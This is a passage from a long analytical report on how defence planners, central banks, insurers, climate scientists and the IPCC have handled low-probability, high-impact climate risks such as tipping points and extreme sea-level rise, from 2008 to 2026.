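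In the United States, climate planning continued under both parties until 2025. During Trump's first term, Defence Secretary James Mattis and other senior officials treated climate change as a threat multiplier, and the intelligence chief, Dan Coats, included it in his annual threat reports. In March 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review to remove references to climate change from mission statements and planning documents, in a memo that called the subject "unrelated to the Department's mission", according to Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*. The Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate and other topics, which it said would save $30 million. The navy secretary ended the navy's climate programme in April, according to Axios's *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025).

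The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment left out climate change in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). It left it out again in 2026 (Sikorsky, *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, 2026).

Hegseth still allowed the services to strengthen bases against extreme weather, assess how weather affects operations and carry out environmental assessments. Allowing planning for weather but not for climate protects against storms and floods that commanders have already seen, and leaves out the part of the risk that nobody has yet experienced. Will Rogers, who had advised the army secretary on climate under Biden, objected that military buildings are designed to last 50 years and that planners should not base them on tomorrow's weather.

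### Carney and the short horizons of finance

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described the same problem in finance. In September 2015 he told insurers at Lloyd's that climate change was a "tragedy of the horizon" because its worst effects would come long after the two or three years that matter for interest rates and the decade or so that matters for financial stability. By the time climate change was a clear danger to the financial system, he said, it might be too late to do much about it.

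Carney listed three ways climate change could cause losses. Storms and floods destroy property, victims may sue polluters, and a sudden move away from fossil fuels could make oil and coal investments worthless. That move could happen within a banker's career even if the planet warmed only moderately, and it would result from climate policy rather than extreme warming. Supervisors could therefore take up climate change without taking a position on the risk of extreme warming.

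The main practical result was disclosure. In 2017 an international task force led by Michael Bloomberg recommended what companies should tell investors about climate risk, and Britain later made such reporting compulsory for its largest companies. Disclosure rules give investors more information, but they do not require banks to hold extra capital against a catastrophe.

### How the central banks built their scenarios

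In December 2017 eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which grew to well over 100 members. Its best-known product is a set of scenarios that supervisors use to test banks.

Modellers start with an assumption about policy, such as net zero emissions by 2050, a delayed and abrupt change, or no new policies. Integrated assessment models with detailed energy systems calculate a low-cost mix of fuels and the carbon price needed to bring it about. A climate model converts the resulting emissions into warming, and a damage function converts warming into lost output. A macroeconomic model estimates how the carbon price and lost output would affect growth, inflation and interest rates. A bank applies these figures to its loans to see which borrowers might default.

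The method gives much more detail about coal companies than about catastrophe. In the scenario with no new policies, the world warms by about 3°C by 2100. The damage function omits tipping points, a gap the NGFS acknowledges.

The Bank of England's 2021 exercise tested banks and insurers against three climate scenarios over 30 years. The harshest assumed that warming would reach 3.3°C by 2050, to bring effects expected much later into the test period. The results, published in May 2022, showed losses averaging roughly 10 to 15% of the firms' annual profits across the scenarios, which would be a serious drag but would not ruin them. The Bank had said from the start that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements.

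The European Central Bank went a little further by announcing plans in 2021 for new capital requirements for banks with high climate risks, according to the American intelligence estimate. But its 2022 climate stress test had no direct effect on the capital that banks had to hold.

### Green swans and the actuaries' complaint

Some central bankers used fat-tail reasoning openly. In January 2020 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and the Banque de France published *The Green Swan*, by Patrick Bolton and colleagues. The title adapts "black swan", Nassim Taleb's name for a rare, extreme event that people explain only afterwards. Bolton and colleagues argued that climate losses follow fat-tailed distributions that records of past losses cannot reveal. They thought better models would not solve this, because the deepest uncertainty concerns how nature,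 politics and the economy will affect one another.

Their conclusion was unusual for a tail argument because it limited what their own institutions could do. After a climate shock, governments and investors might press central banks to become "climate rescuers of last resort" by buying assets that had lost their value. But central banks can't reverse sea-level rise, so the book relied mainly on governments for prevention. This division of labour is sensible, but it also let supervisors agree with the book without changing any rules.

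Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, attacked the scenarios more directly. Their British professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, had already contributed to King's assessment, where its past president argued that climate policy should aim to keep the chance of a very bad outcome acceptably small. In 2023 it published *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* with the University of Exeter, objecting that some models used by financial firms showed only mild losses, or even gains, in a very hot world because they left out tipping points, rising seas and mass migration. The actuaries recommended starting from the level of loss that would amount to ruin and working backwards.

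The critique of the models is strong, and the NGFS partly concedes it, but the actuaries' own figures are weaker. Their January 2025 warning that world output could fall by half between 2070 and 2090 rests on judgement about the effects of severe warming, as Weitzman's damage estimates did.

By then the NGFS had raised its damage estimates, which proved hard to get right. In November 2024 it adopted a damage function based on a study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They estimated that past emissions and those already unavoidable would lower average incomes by 19% by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming. Other researchers found that the economic data for Uzbekistan were faulty, and that leaving them out cut the estimated loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the study in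 December 2025. The team's corrected estimate for mid-century was 17%, with a wider margin of error.

The study had measured how ordinary changes in temperature and rainfall affect growth, so its failure is not evidence about tipping points. The failure did weaken the best-known attempt to include larger losses in the official scenarios, but it did not address the actuaries' complaint about the tail.

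The US Federal Reserve had already left the NGFS in January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, because the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. It had joined in December 2020 and later run a trial exercise with six large banks, with no consequences for their capital. In October 2025, the Fed and two other regulators also dropped their guidance on how large banks should manage climate risk.

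### Why reinsurers can wait

Property insurers mostly do not need to know how bad the tail is, though advocates of the insurance argument often assume they do. These insurers buy *reinsurance*, which covers their own largest losses, and the contracts usually last a year.

Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay $500 million if a major hurricane strikes, and the chance is 2% a year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, and the reinsurer might charge $20 million to cover the risk and make a profit. If warming raises the chance by 3% each year, so that 2% becomes 2.06% a year later, an estimate based on last year's odds understates the expected cost by only about 3%. The reinsurer can correct its price at the next renewal. Over 30 years, the average expected cost would be about 59% higher than in the first year, and a mistake about the pace of warming could bankrupt a reinsurer that had fixed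 its price for that long.

Prices therefore follow recent losses and the amount of capital available. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, the price of reinsurance against natural catastrophes rose by more than a third at the January 2023 renewals, according to the broker Howden's index. It fell two years later as investors returned. These changes are weak evidence of what reinsurers expect in 2100.

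An insurer can also stop selling policies. State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, stopped accepting new applications there in May 2023. Homeowners can't leave so easily, because many have a 30-year mortgage, and their policy may not be renewed next year. The long-term risk falls on them, their lenders and the public schemes that insure people private companies turn away.

The 1-in-200 capital rule exists because a yearly contract does not protect a reinsurer from one terrible year. But it only tests whether a firm can survive the next 12 months, so a firm can pass every year while the climate moves steadily towards conditions in which nobody can buy cover.

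Fat-tail reasoning reached the first level of influence in the Pentagon's scenario and the central bankers' "green swan". It may have reached the third in the British forces' planning for up to 4°C of warming. The term "threat multiplier" changed official wording for more than a decade, but the argument behind it was about likely harm, not extreme risks, and Washington had dropped it by the end of 2025.

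## Tipping points and "Hothouse Earth", 2008 to 2026

The actuaries objected that the central banks' scenarios left out tipping points. Economists who priced carbon had mostly left them out too. Among climate scientists, however, the tipping point had become the best-known way to describe a catastrophe, and it offered a physical mechanism for the extreme outcomes in the tail. Scientists have tried since 2008 to work out where the thresholds are, and some now think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good.

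### How an ocean current could shut down

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north. As the water cools and some of it evaporates, the rest becomes saltier and denser. It sinks and flows back south at depth, and more surface water follows it north. Rain and meltwater from Greenland dilute the salt and slow the current. A slower current brings less salt north, which slows it further.

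Most feedbacks of this kind only amplify a change. A tipping point requires a feedback strong enough that each round produces a further change at least as large as the one before, as Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues explain in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022).

A simplified version of a model that the oceanographer Henry Stommel published in 1961 shows where the threshold comes from. The cold of the northern water drives the current with a strength of 1, and its lower salinity opposes the current with a strength of S, so the flow is 1 − S. Fresh water arrives at a rate F, and the flow carries it away at a rate of S(1 − S). The current is steady when the two rates match. The removal rate peaks at 0.25, when the flow has fallen to half its full strength. If F rises above 0.25, the northern water keeps getting fresher until the current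 stops and weakly reverses.

| Fresh water added (F) | Flow if the current is still running | Flow if it has already collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | recovers to 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| 0.26 | collapses | −0.21 |

If F rises to 0.26 and then falls back to 0.20, the flow does not return to 0.72, because the northern water is now too fresh to sink. In this model the current restarts only when the extra fresh water falls to zero. Scientists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. The real ocean is more complicated, but hysteresis is why cooling the planet after an overshoot might not undo the changes caused by warming.

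Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate, with low confidence, that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse at about 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. They estimate that the collapse would take about 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. It would cool parts of the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10°C, weaken the monsoons in Africa and Asia, and dry out parts of the Amazon.

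The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. The circulation has switched abruptly several times in the distant past. Some reconstructions suggest that it has weakened by about 15% in the past 50 years, but the IPCC has low confidence in any historical trend. A system near a tipping point should recover more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers have found signs of this in indirect records of the current.

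The circulation collapsed in three runs of one climate model, at 1.4 to 1.9°C of warming, and in two runs of another, at 2.2 to 2.5°C. The other models of the same generation showed a gradual decline. They may understate the risk of collapse, since the IPCC judged that such models tend to make the circulation unrealistically stable, and they leave out the rapid melting of Greenland.

### Looking for the thresholds

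The phrase "tipping point" came from studies of American neighbourhoods that changed from mostly white to mostly Black. Thomas Schelling, who later sat on the Copenhagen Consensus panel, helped develop the idea. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase popular, and the climate scientist James Hansen used it in a 2005 lecture about dangerous warming. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, recount that Hansen later told a state regulator that the emissions of a single Iowa coal plant could push ice sheets past a tipping point.

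In 2008, Tim Lenton and colleagues made the first systematic list of parts of the climate system that human activity could tip, naming nine. They admitted that few tipping points were convincingly established, but cited a growing political demand to "define and justify binding temperature targets". The EU had adopted its 2°C limit 12 years earlier, so politicians chose the number first and scientists then looked for thresholds that might support it.

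The 2022 reassessment drew on more than a decade of further research. It listed nine systems of global importance and seven of regional importance, including these:

| System | Threshold, best estimate (range) | Time to play out | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years | +0.13°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years | +0.05°C |
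| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | 10 years | negligible |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years | +0.1 to 0.2°C |
| Northern permafrost (collapse) | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years | +0.2 to 0.4°C |
| Atlantic circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years | −0.5°C |

In 2008 the estimated tipping range for both the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation was 3.5 to 5.5°C of warming. New evidence later moved the danger in West Antarctica much closer. Further research widened the range for the Atlantic circulation at both ends, which suggests that the earlier scientists had been too confident.

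Research has also favored some tipping points over others. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points* (2026) counts 20,736 records on 14 systems from 2000 to 2025. Greenland and the Atlantic circulation got most of the attention. The subpolar gyre, a smaller Atlantic system south of Greenland, got much less, although its estimated threshold is just 1.8°C of warming and its collapse might take only a decade.

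### What "Hothouse Earth" claimed

In August 2018, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues asked in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* whether tipping points could set each other off. Melting in Greenland, for example, might slow the Atlantic circulation, which would let heat build up in the Southern Ocean and speed the loss of ice in East Antarctica. They argued that past some planetary threshold, such a cascade could keep warming the Earth even as people cut their emissions, an outcome they called "Hothouse Earth".

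They wrote that "we cannot exclude the risk" of such a cascade even if countries met the Paris limits. They suggested a threshold as low as 2°C because they were "taking a risk-averse approach", and they called the paper an initial analysis that needed proper modelling. Like the Pentagon's cold scenario, the paper made a tail argument without estimating the probability of the outcome.

Steffen and colleagues estimated that, with about 2°C of warming, the feedbacks they could quantify would add a modest 0.47°C by 2100. More than half of that, 0.25°C, comes from land and oceans absorbing less carbon dioxide, a process with no apparent threshold. Thawing permafrost and dying forests add only 0.20°C. But they also wrote that some feedbacks might start this century and grow over hundreds or thousands of years.

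The 2022 estimates don't make a hothouse look likely either. Of the seven global systems with best-estimate thresholds of 4°C or less, five would add to warming, by at most about 0.8°C in total. Permafrost and the Amazon would add about 0.6°C of that over roughly a century, and melting ice sheets would add the rest over millennia. The other two systems, both in the Atlantic, would each cool the planet by about 0.5°C. These figures leave out gradual feedbacks, but they are small compared with the warming in the hothouse that Steffen and colleagues described.

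The paper made the front pages. The Guardian's headline, as quoted by the reviewer Angus, was "Domino-effect of climate events could move Earth into a 'hothouse' state". Physics World and the news site Eco-Business both used the headline "Hothouse Earth could soon be unavoidable". Journalists kept the "could", and the paper did give a threshold that might be only decades away. But "soon" suggests that the heat would also come soon, whereas Steffen and colleagues were writing mostly about centuries.

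The scientists also helped to make the story frightening. They chose the name "Hothouse Earth", and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's press release, *Planet at risk of heading towards Hothouse Earth state* (2018), quoted co-author Johan Rockström as saying that places on Earth "will become uninhabitable" if the hothouse became reality.

In *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, Ripple et al. (2026) restated the Hothouse Earth argument as the world was about to pass 1.5°C of warming. They argued that the higher and longer the overshoot, the greater the chance of starting feedbacks that later emissions cuts could not stop. This version is easier to defend because it does not depend on there being a planetary threshold at a particular temperature.

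### The Global Tipping Points reports

Lenton, now at the University of Exeter, led two large reviews that took the idea to governments. More than 200 researchers contributed to the first, in 2023. The second, the university's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, had 160 authors and came out a month before COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil. It concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of warming, and argued that governments that wait for certainty will act too late.

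They also wrote that the Atlantic circulation was "at risk of collapse below 2°C". That fits the low end of the 2022 range, but they left the best estimate, 4°C, out of the key messages. A politician who read only those messages could easily mistake an unlikely outcome for the expected one, as readers of the RCP8.5 studies did.

News coverage simplified the coral finding. 404 Media's *Earth's Climate Has Passed Its First Irreversible Tipping Point* described the reefs as "past a point of no return". The original finding was that extensive reefs would be lost unless people reversed global warming, that small refuges might survive, and that bringing warming back towards 1°C could prevent permanent loss.

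The reports also promoted "positive tipping points", in which a good change speeds itself up. Solar panels, for example, have become about a quarter cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity. The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 report that Brazil wanted to move the story of tipping points "from fear to hope".

### The dispute over the term

Kopp and colleagues think the term "tipping point" misleads people about the science. An ice sheet that passes its threshold may take thousands of years to melt, which is not abrupt. Arctic summer sea ice was the first proposed climate tipping point, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to emissions. Even the Atlantic circulation may have no single threshold. In one NASA model, it collapsed in some runs and survived in others with identical greenhouse gases.

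They also argue that people mistake political limits for physical ones. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that participants in the climate talks often confused tipping points with the agreed temperature limits. Manjana Milkoreit, who reported this, later co-edited the 2025 Exeter report, so critics are not the only ones who have raised the problem. If the public expects a catastrophe at 1.5°C and none is visible when the world gets there, some people may stop believing the scientists, and others may give up or call for reckless attempts to cool the planet.

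Kopp and colleagues present much of this as hypotheses to test, and the few experiments on how people respond to tipping points are inconclusive. Their point about 1.5°C is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the threshold for the Atlantic circulation is somewhere between 1.4 and 8°C, most likely at 4°C, and that its probability falls in a straight line on either side. The chance of having passed it is then less than 0.1% at 1.5°C of warming, 2% at 2°C, 15% at 3°C and 39% at 4°C. The same method gives 32% at 1.5°C and 70% at 2°C for Greenland. The straight lines are an assumption, but any smooth curve would also give a risk that rises steadily with warming, so an abrupt threshold in an unknown place gives planners no reason to expect a sudden jump in risk at 1.5°C.

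Defenders of the term answer that projections of gradual change hide irreversible losses. A forecast of sea level in 2100 would look much the same whether or not Greenland had passed its threshold, even though passing it would commit future generations to metres of further rise. Standard cost-benefit analysis also gives this difference almost no weight. At the Stern Review's 1.4% discount rate, a loss of $100 in a thousand years counts as about a hundredth of a cent today.

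Kopp and colleagues reply that people can adapt much more easily to a sea-level rise of several metres over many centuries than over one or two. They still want governments to plan for such outcomes, but they describe them as "potential surprises" of unknown likelihood. Michael Oppenheimer, one of these critics, co-wrote the history of the 1992 climate treaty, whose early advisers had also used the word "surprises". The critics' wording is more accurate about the tail because it doesn't imply that anyone knows where the danger starts, but it is much less useful to campaigners.

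Scientists from both camps met in Paris in November 2025, before work began on the IPCC's next assessment. The preface to their report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026), says inconsistent terms and "emotive communication narratives" have confused the public and, in some cases, caused people to disengage. The participants recommended clearer definitions, and the IPCC is giving the subject its own chapter for the first time.

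### Iceland and the National Security Council

Tipping points seem to have had little direct influence on emissions policy. When the House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, less than a year after the Hothouse paper, its motion cited the emissions cuts needed to stay within 1.5°C and did not cite a cascade of tipping points. Kopp and colleagues accept that worries about abrupt change arguably contributed to the temperature limits, but think economic harm and the needs of vulnerable countries mattered more.

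Research funding is a clearer case. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £81 million to an early-warning system for tipping points, focused on the Greenland ice sheet and the neglected subpolar gyre.

Iceland has gone furthest in treating a tipping point as a security threat. Its government classed a collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a national security concern, which allowed it to plan for the worst case, Withers and Jacobsen reported in November 2025 in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said it was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had gone before the country's National Security Council as a potential existential threat. Other northern European governments were weighing the same risk in their adaptation plans, according to Down To Earth's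 *Another Ice Age?*.

The decision fits the tail argument well, since Iceland acted on a possibility that most models do not predict. Iceland is too small to change the odds by cutting its own emissions, so preparing is the most useful thing it can do alone. The argument reached the second level of influence in Iceland, where it changed an official classification, and the third in Britain, through research funding. Both governments decided to prepare for or study the danger, which costs far less than preventing it.

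## How the IPCC has treated unlikely, severe outcomes, 1990 to 2026

Governments usually start with the IPCC's reports when deciding how seriously to take the possible collapse of an ice sheet or an ocean current. The IPCC has discussed such events since its first report in 1990, but for many years it kept them apart from its main projections. Its procedures favour outcomes that scientists can measure well.

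### How a report is made

The IPCC assesses published research and does none itself. Its 195 member governments choose which reports to commission and agree on the chapter outlines. Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups, on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The scientists also draft a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. In 2021 about 300 delegates spent eleven days on the physical science summary, according to IISD's *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible*.

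Any delegate can challenge any sentence, and the authors then have to defend it from the full report. That is easy when the sentence gives a number that many studies support, and much harder when it warns of something nobody has observed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records that, at that year's session, Saudi Arabia questioned a statement about trends in tropical cyclones because the authors had only low confidence in it. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that the IPCC had included such findings before when they might matter for policy, and the statement stayed.

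Delegates ask for stronger wording as well as weaker. India wanted to call human influence the "sole" cause of recent sea-level rise, but the authors kept "very likely the main driver". Others asked for a note that climate sensitivity above 5°C could not be ruled out. The approved paragraph omits the note, but it gives the range as 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower figure and only medium confidence in the upper one.

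### Words for probabilities

IPCC authors use fixed terms for ranges of probability. In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The scale has no further divisions below 1%, so a 1-in-200 chance of ruin, the figure in Weitzman's example, would get the same label as a one-in-a-million chance.

Even the existing likelihood categories can be too broad for planners. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) gives the example of an extreme rainstorm that scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 0 to 5%. Flood managers might respond very differently to a 5% chance than to a 1% chance. Most of the paper's authors had worked on IPCC reports, and they wanted the IPCC to make more use of methods that don't depend on precise odds.

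A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. A low-confidence finding rests on thin or disputed evidence but may still be true. But guidance written in 2000 defined "very low confidence" as a probability of 0 to 5%, so an author who admitted to thin evidence for a worst case was also calling it improbable. New guidance in 2010 separated the two scales, which let authors label an alarming possibility low confidence without implying anything about its odds.

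The IPCC also does not assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. Some scientists pressed for probabilities around 2000, but the scenario developers refused because future emissions depend on technology and human choices that nobody can forecast. The reports therefore estimate how much warming would follow from a given emissions path. Anyone who wants the overall chance of 4°C of warming, which is where a tail argument usually starts, has to estimate the probability of each emissions path separately.

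The IPCC also did not add up the cost of climate change in a way that could include catastrophes. Its economists tried to price global damage for the 1995 report, but the attempt collapsed in a dispute over whether to value lives in poor countries at less than lives in rich ones. For the next four assessments, the IPCC left governments to decide what counted as dangerous.

### From "surprises" to a defined category

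In its 1990 summary, the IPCC was confident that research would reduce the uncertainties, but added that "we cannot rule out surprises". The second assessment, in 1995, explained that some predictions might never be reliable because the climate system is non-linear. In 2001 the IPCC introduced a chart that became known as the "burning embers", in which vertical bars change from cool to hot colours as risk increases with warming. One of the five bars covered "large-scale singular events", such as the loss of an ice sheet.

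The fourth assessment, in 2007, brought abrupt change into the summaries for policymakers, according to the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate science. The full report on physical science had a box on systems that might change abruptly, including the Atlantic circulation, Arctic sea ice and the ice sheets. The IPCC judged a large abrupt transition in the circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10%.

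The IPCC's 2013 report repeated the judgement that the chance of an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation before 2100 was at most 10%. Its 2021 report instead expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, which no longer limits the chance to 10%. The IPCC had become less sure, but a minister could easily miss this because the new wording sounds reassuring.

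A 2012 special report on extreme events encouraged authors to give governments important information even when they could not be highly confident in it, and the fifth assessment contained many more such statements than the fourth. The sixth assessment, in 2021 and 2022, added a formal category for *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*. Its glossary defines them as outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known" and whose effects on society and ecosystems could be high. The IPCC listed ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and much greater warming than expected, and said these "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment".

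The definition covers events that scientists have good evidence are rare, and also events when they have no idea how likely they are. These call for different responses. Weitzman was mainly concerned about the second kind, but the label "low-likelihood" suggests that somebody has estimated the odds.

The IPCC used *storylines* for unlikely, severe outcomes. These are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. One describes a world whose climate sensitivity is above the very likely range, and another describes a rapid loss of polar ice.

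### Two metres by 2100

The ice storyline is the most developed, and it fills a gap in earlier projections. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood them too poorly, and warned that it could not exclude larger values. People who saw only the range could mistake 59 centimetres for the maximum. In 2013 the IPCC raised the range to between 52 and 98 centimetres by 2100 under the highest emissions scenario, and noted that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre.

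In 2021 the IPCC published a figure for the poorly understood processes alongside its standard ranges for sea-level rise. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* gives the main figures for 2100 as rises above the 1995 to 2014 average.

| Emissions | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
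| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Very high, with poorly understood ice-sheet processes | approaching 2 m | approaching 5 m |

The ranges in the first three rows are "likely" ones, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. With very high emissions, there is about a one-in-six chance of more than 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 from processes that scientists understand fairly well. The IPCC had only medium confidence in these ranges and gave no probability for the bottom row.

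Several things would have to go wrong to produce such an extreme rise in sea level. The floating ice shelves around Antarctica, which hold back the ice on land, might break up earlier than expected. Where the ground under an ice sheet slopes downwards inland, a retreating edge exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. The break-up of the shelves might also leave ice cliffs too tall to support their own weight. Scientists disagree about how quickly any of this could happen, and some doubt that the cliffs would collapse as modelled. Greenland might also lose ice faster than projected.

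The bottom row assumes both a severe response from the ice and an emissions path that the same report described as unlikely, so two metres is not a forecast. The row is still useful to someone designing a sea wall that might have to last until 2150, because by then the possible rise is more than two and a half times the top of the likely range.

The projections also gave a range of dates for each sea level, as well as a range of sea levels for each date. An engineer whose defences fail at one metre can then compare how soon that might happen with how long a replacement would take to build. The IPCC's working group on impacts used the high-end figures to test whether coastal plans could be adjusted in time. The Dutch government and flood managers in New Zealand already plan this way. They choose measures that work tolerably well in many possible futures, and decide in advance what would make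 them change course.

People can use this method without knowing the probability of a two-metre rise. It helps them cope with severe outcomes but, unlike the insurance argument, gives little guidance on how much to spend on making those outcomes less likely.

### Do the reports understate the tail?

Some critics think the IPCC plays down the worst outcomes. In *What Lies Beneath*, published by an Australian think tank in 2017 and expanded in 2018 with a foreword by the German physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, David Spratt and Ian Dunlop argued that scientific consensus and government approval both favour the least alarming wording. The 2007 sea-level range supports their case, because the IPCC's authors knew it left out ice processes that might matter most. It gives less support to their complaint about governments, since the IPCC's authors omitted those processes for scientific reasons.

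Specialists in risk analysis made more technical criticisms. They thought the IPCC relied too much on numerical probabilities that the evidence could not support, focused too much on average estimates and too little on tails, and did not adequately explain the basis for its low-confidence judgements.

Luke Kemp and ten co-authors, including Schellnhuber and several scientists who had worked on the Hothouse Earth paper, extended the complaint to climate research in general. Their 2022 article *Climate Endgame*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asked whether climate change could cause societies to collapse or even drive humans to extinction, and argued that scientists had hardly studied the question. They suggested that the Paris limits had led researchers to focus on warming of 1.5 and 2°C. They called for more research on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might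 worsen one another, and for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

The reports' lack of attention, which the British risk assessment of 2015 had also noted, is not evidence that the danger is small. It does not prove that the danger is large either, since scientists might reasonably neglect a world they think will not happen.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They objected that studies of extreme emissions had been common for years. The IPCC has overstated harm too. Its 2007 report on impacts included a claim, with no sound source, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. It took more care in its 2021 physical science report. Some of the newest climate models warmed implausibly fast, so the IPCC adjusted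 the projections to fit other evidence instead of simply averaging the models.

The use of terms such as "collapse" and "catastrophic" in the reports on impacts has also increased dramatically, according to Zelina Zaiton Ibrahim, an IPCC author who spoke at the WCRP and IPCC workshop in Paris in November 2025. The reports have become much longer too, so the increase is weak evidence that the authors give catastrophe more weight.

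Both sides can be right, because they are describing different extremes. Many studies combined very high emissions with an average climate response, then estimated one kind of harm, such as lost crops. Few looked at a severe response to moderate emissions, or at several harms occurring together. The research the IPCC assessed therefore had too much of one extreme and too little of the other, and better drafting of the summaries could not have fixed that.

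### A chapter and its title

According to IPCC (2025), scientists at the December 2024 planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur added tipping points to the nine cross-cutting topics that IPCC officials had prepared for planning the seventh assessment. Several governments had proposed a special report on the subject, but the IPCC instead gave it a chapter, the eighth in the physical science report.

Two months later, governments meeting in Hangzhou, China, negotiated the draft title, "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), India and Saudi Arabia objected to singling out tipping points, and Saudi Arabia wanted more research before the IPCC assessed them. India proposed "low probability, high impact events" instead. Switzerland, France, Senegal and others defended the original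 term.

Governments settled on a title that names abrupt changes, "low-likelihood high-impact events" and critical thresholds. It mentions tipping points only as one kind of threshold, with a footnote defining them. Governments also deleted an item on case studies and storylines from the outline. At the same session, Saudi Arabia opposed a meeting of experts on tipping points because it might overstate confidence in them. Panama and Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, answered that scientific disagreement was the reason to hold one. Governments postponed the decision on the meeting.

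The meeting eventually took place as the Paris workshop, whose participants recommended dropping "low-likelihood", which governments had put into the chapter's title nine months earlier. They thought it gave the false impression that the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it low. They preferred "high impact potential" events, meaning events "whose probability is not well known" but whose effects would be severe on a large scale. (They noticed that the full acronym would be HIPE, and advised authors to shorten only the first three words.)

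The new term describes what scientists know more accurately, but it covers fewer outcomes. The old definition included outcomes whose probability was low or unknown. The new one would exclude a disaster that scientists were confident had a 1% chance of happening, even though a risk that high is a good reason to take precautions.

Participants also recommended storylines, despite the deletion in Hangzhou, and new versions of the burning embers chart that show the risks with and without tipping. These would help a government imagine the consequences but would not show how likely the events are, a question participants listed among those they still found hardest. Scientists preparing a separate WCRP assessment were considering a formal survey of expert opinion to estimate the odds.

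The workshop's advice does not bind the IPCC or the chapter's authors. The IPCC co-sponsored the meeting but did not review or endorse its conclusions, and the chapter title that governments agreed on still contains "low-likelihood". The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical science report for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Governments and experts will comment on the next draft, and governments will then negotiate the summary line by line. The synthesis of the whole assessment is due by late 2029.

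Concern about the tail has reached the second level of influence in the IPCC. It led to a defined category in 2021, a two-metre figure next to the standard sea-level ranges, and now a chapter. It may have reached the third level in coastal planning, where the high-end figures are easiest to use, but there is no sign that any government cut its emissions faster because of them.

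## How the public responded to catastrophe warnings, 2009 to 2026

Few voters read the IPCC's summaries. Most hear about catastrophic risk from journalists, campaigners and politicians, who have less reason than the IPCC to be careful with a word like "collapse". Some advocates hoped frightening warnings would make people demand deeper emissions cuts, while others feared people would give up or stop listening. Psychologists and political scientists have since tested both ideas on tens of thousands of people. Most messages changed opinions only slightly, and the differences between political and social groups were far larger than the effect of any message.

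### Why knowing more science did not bring agreement

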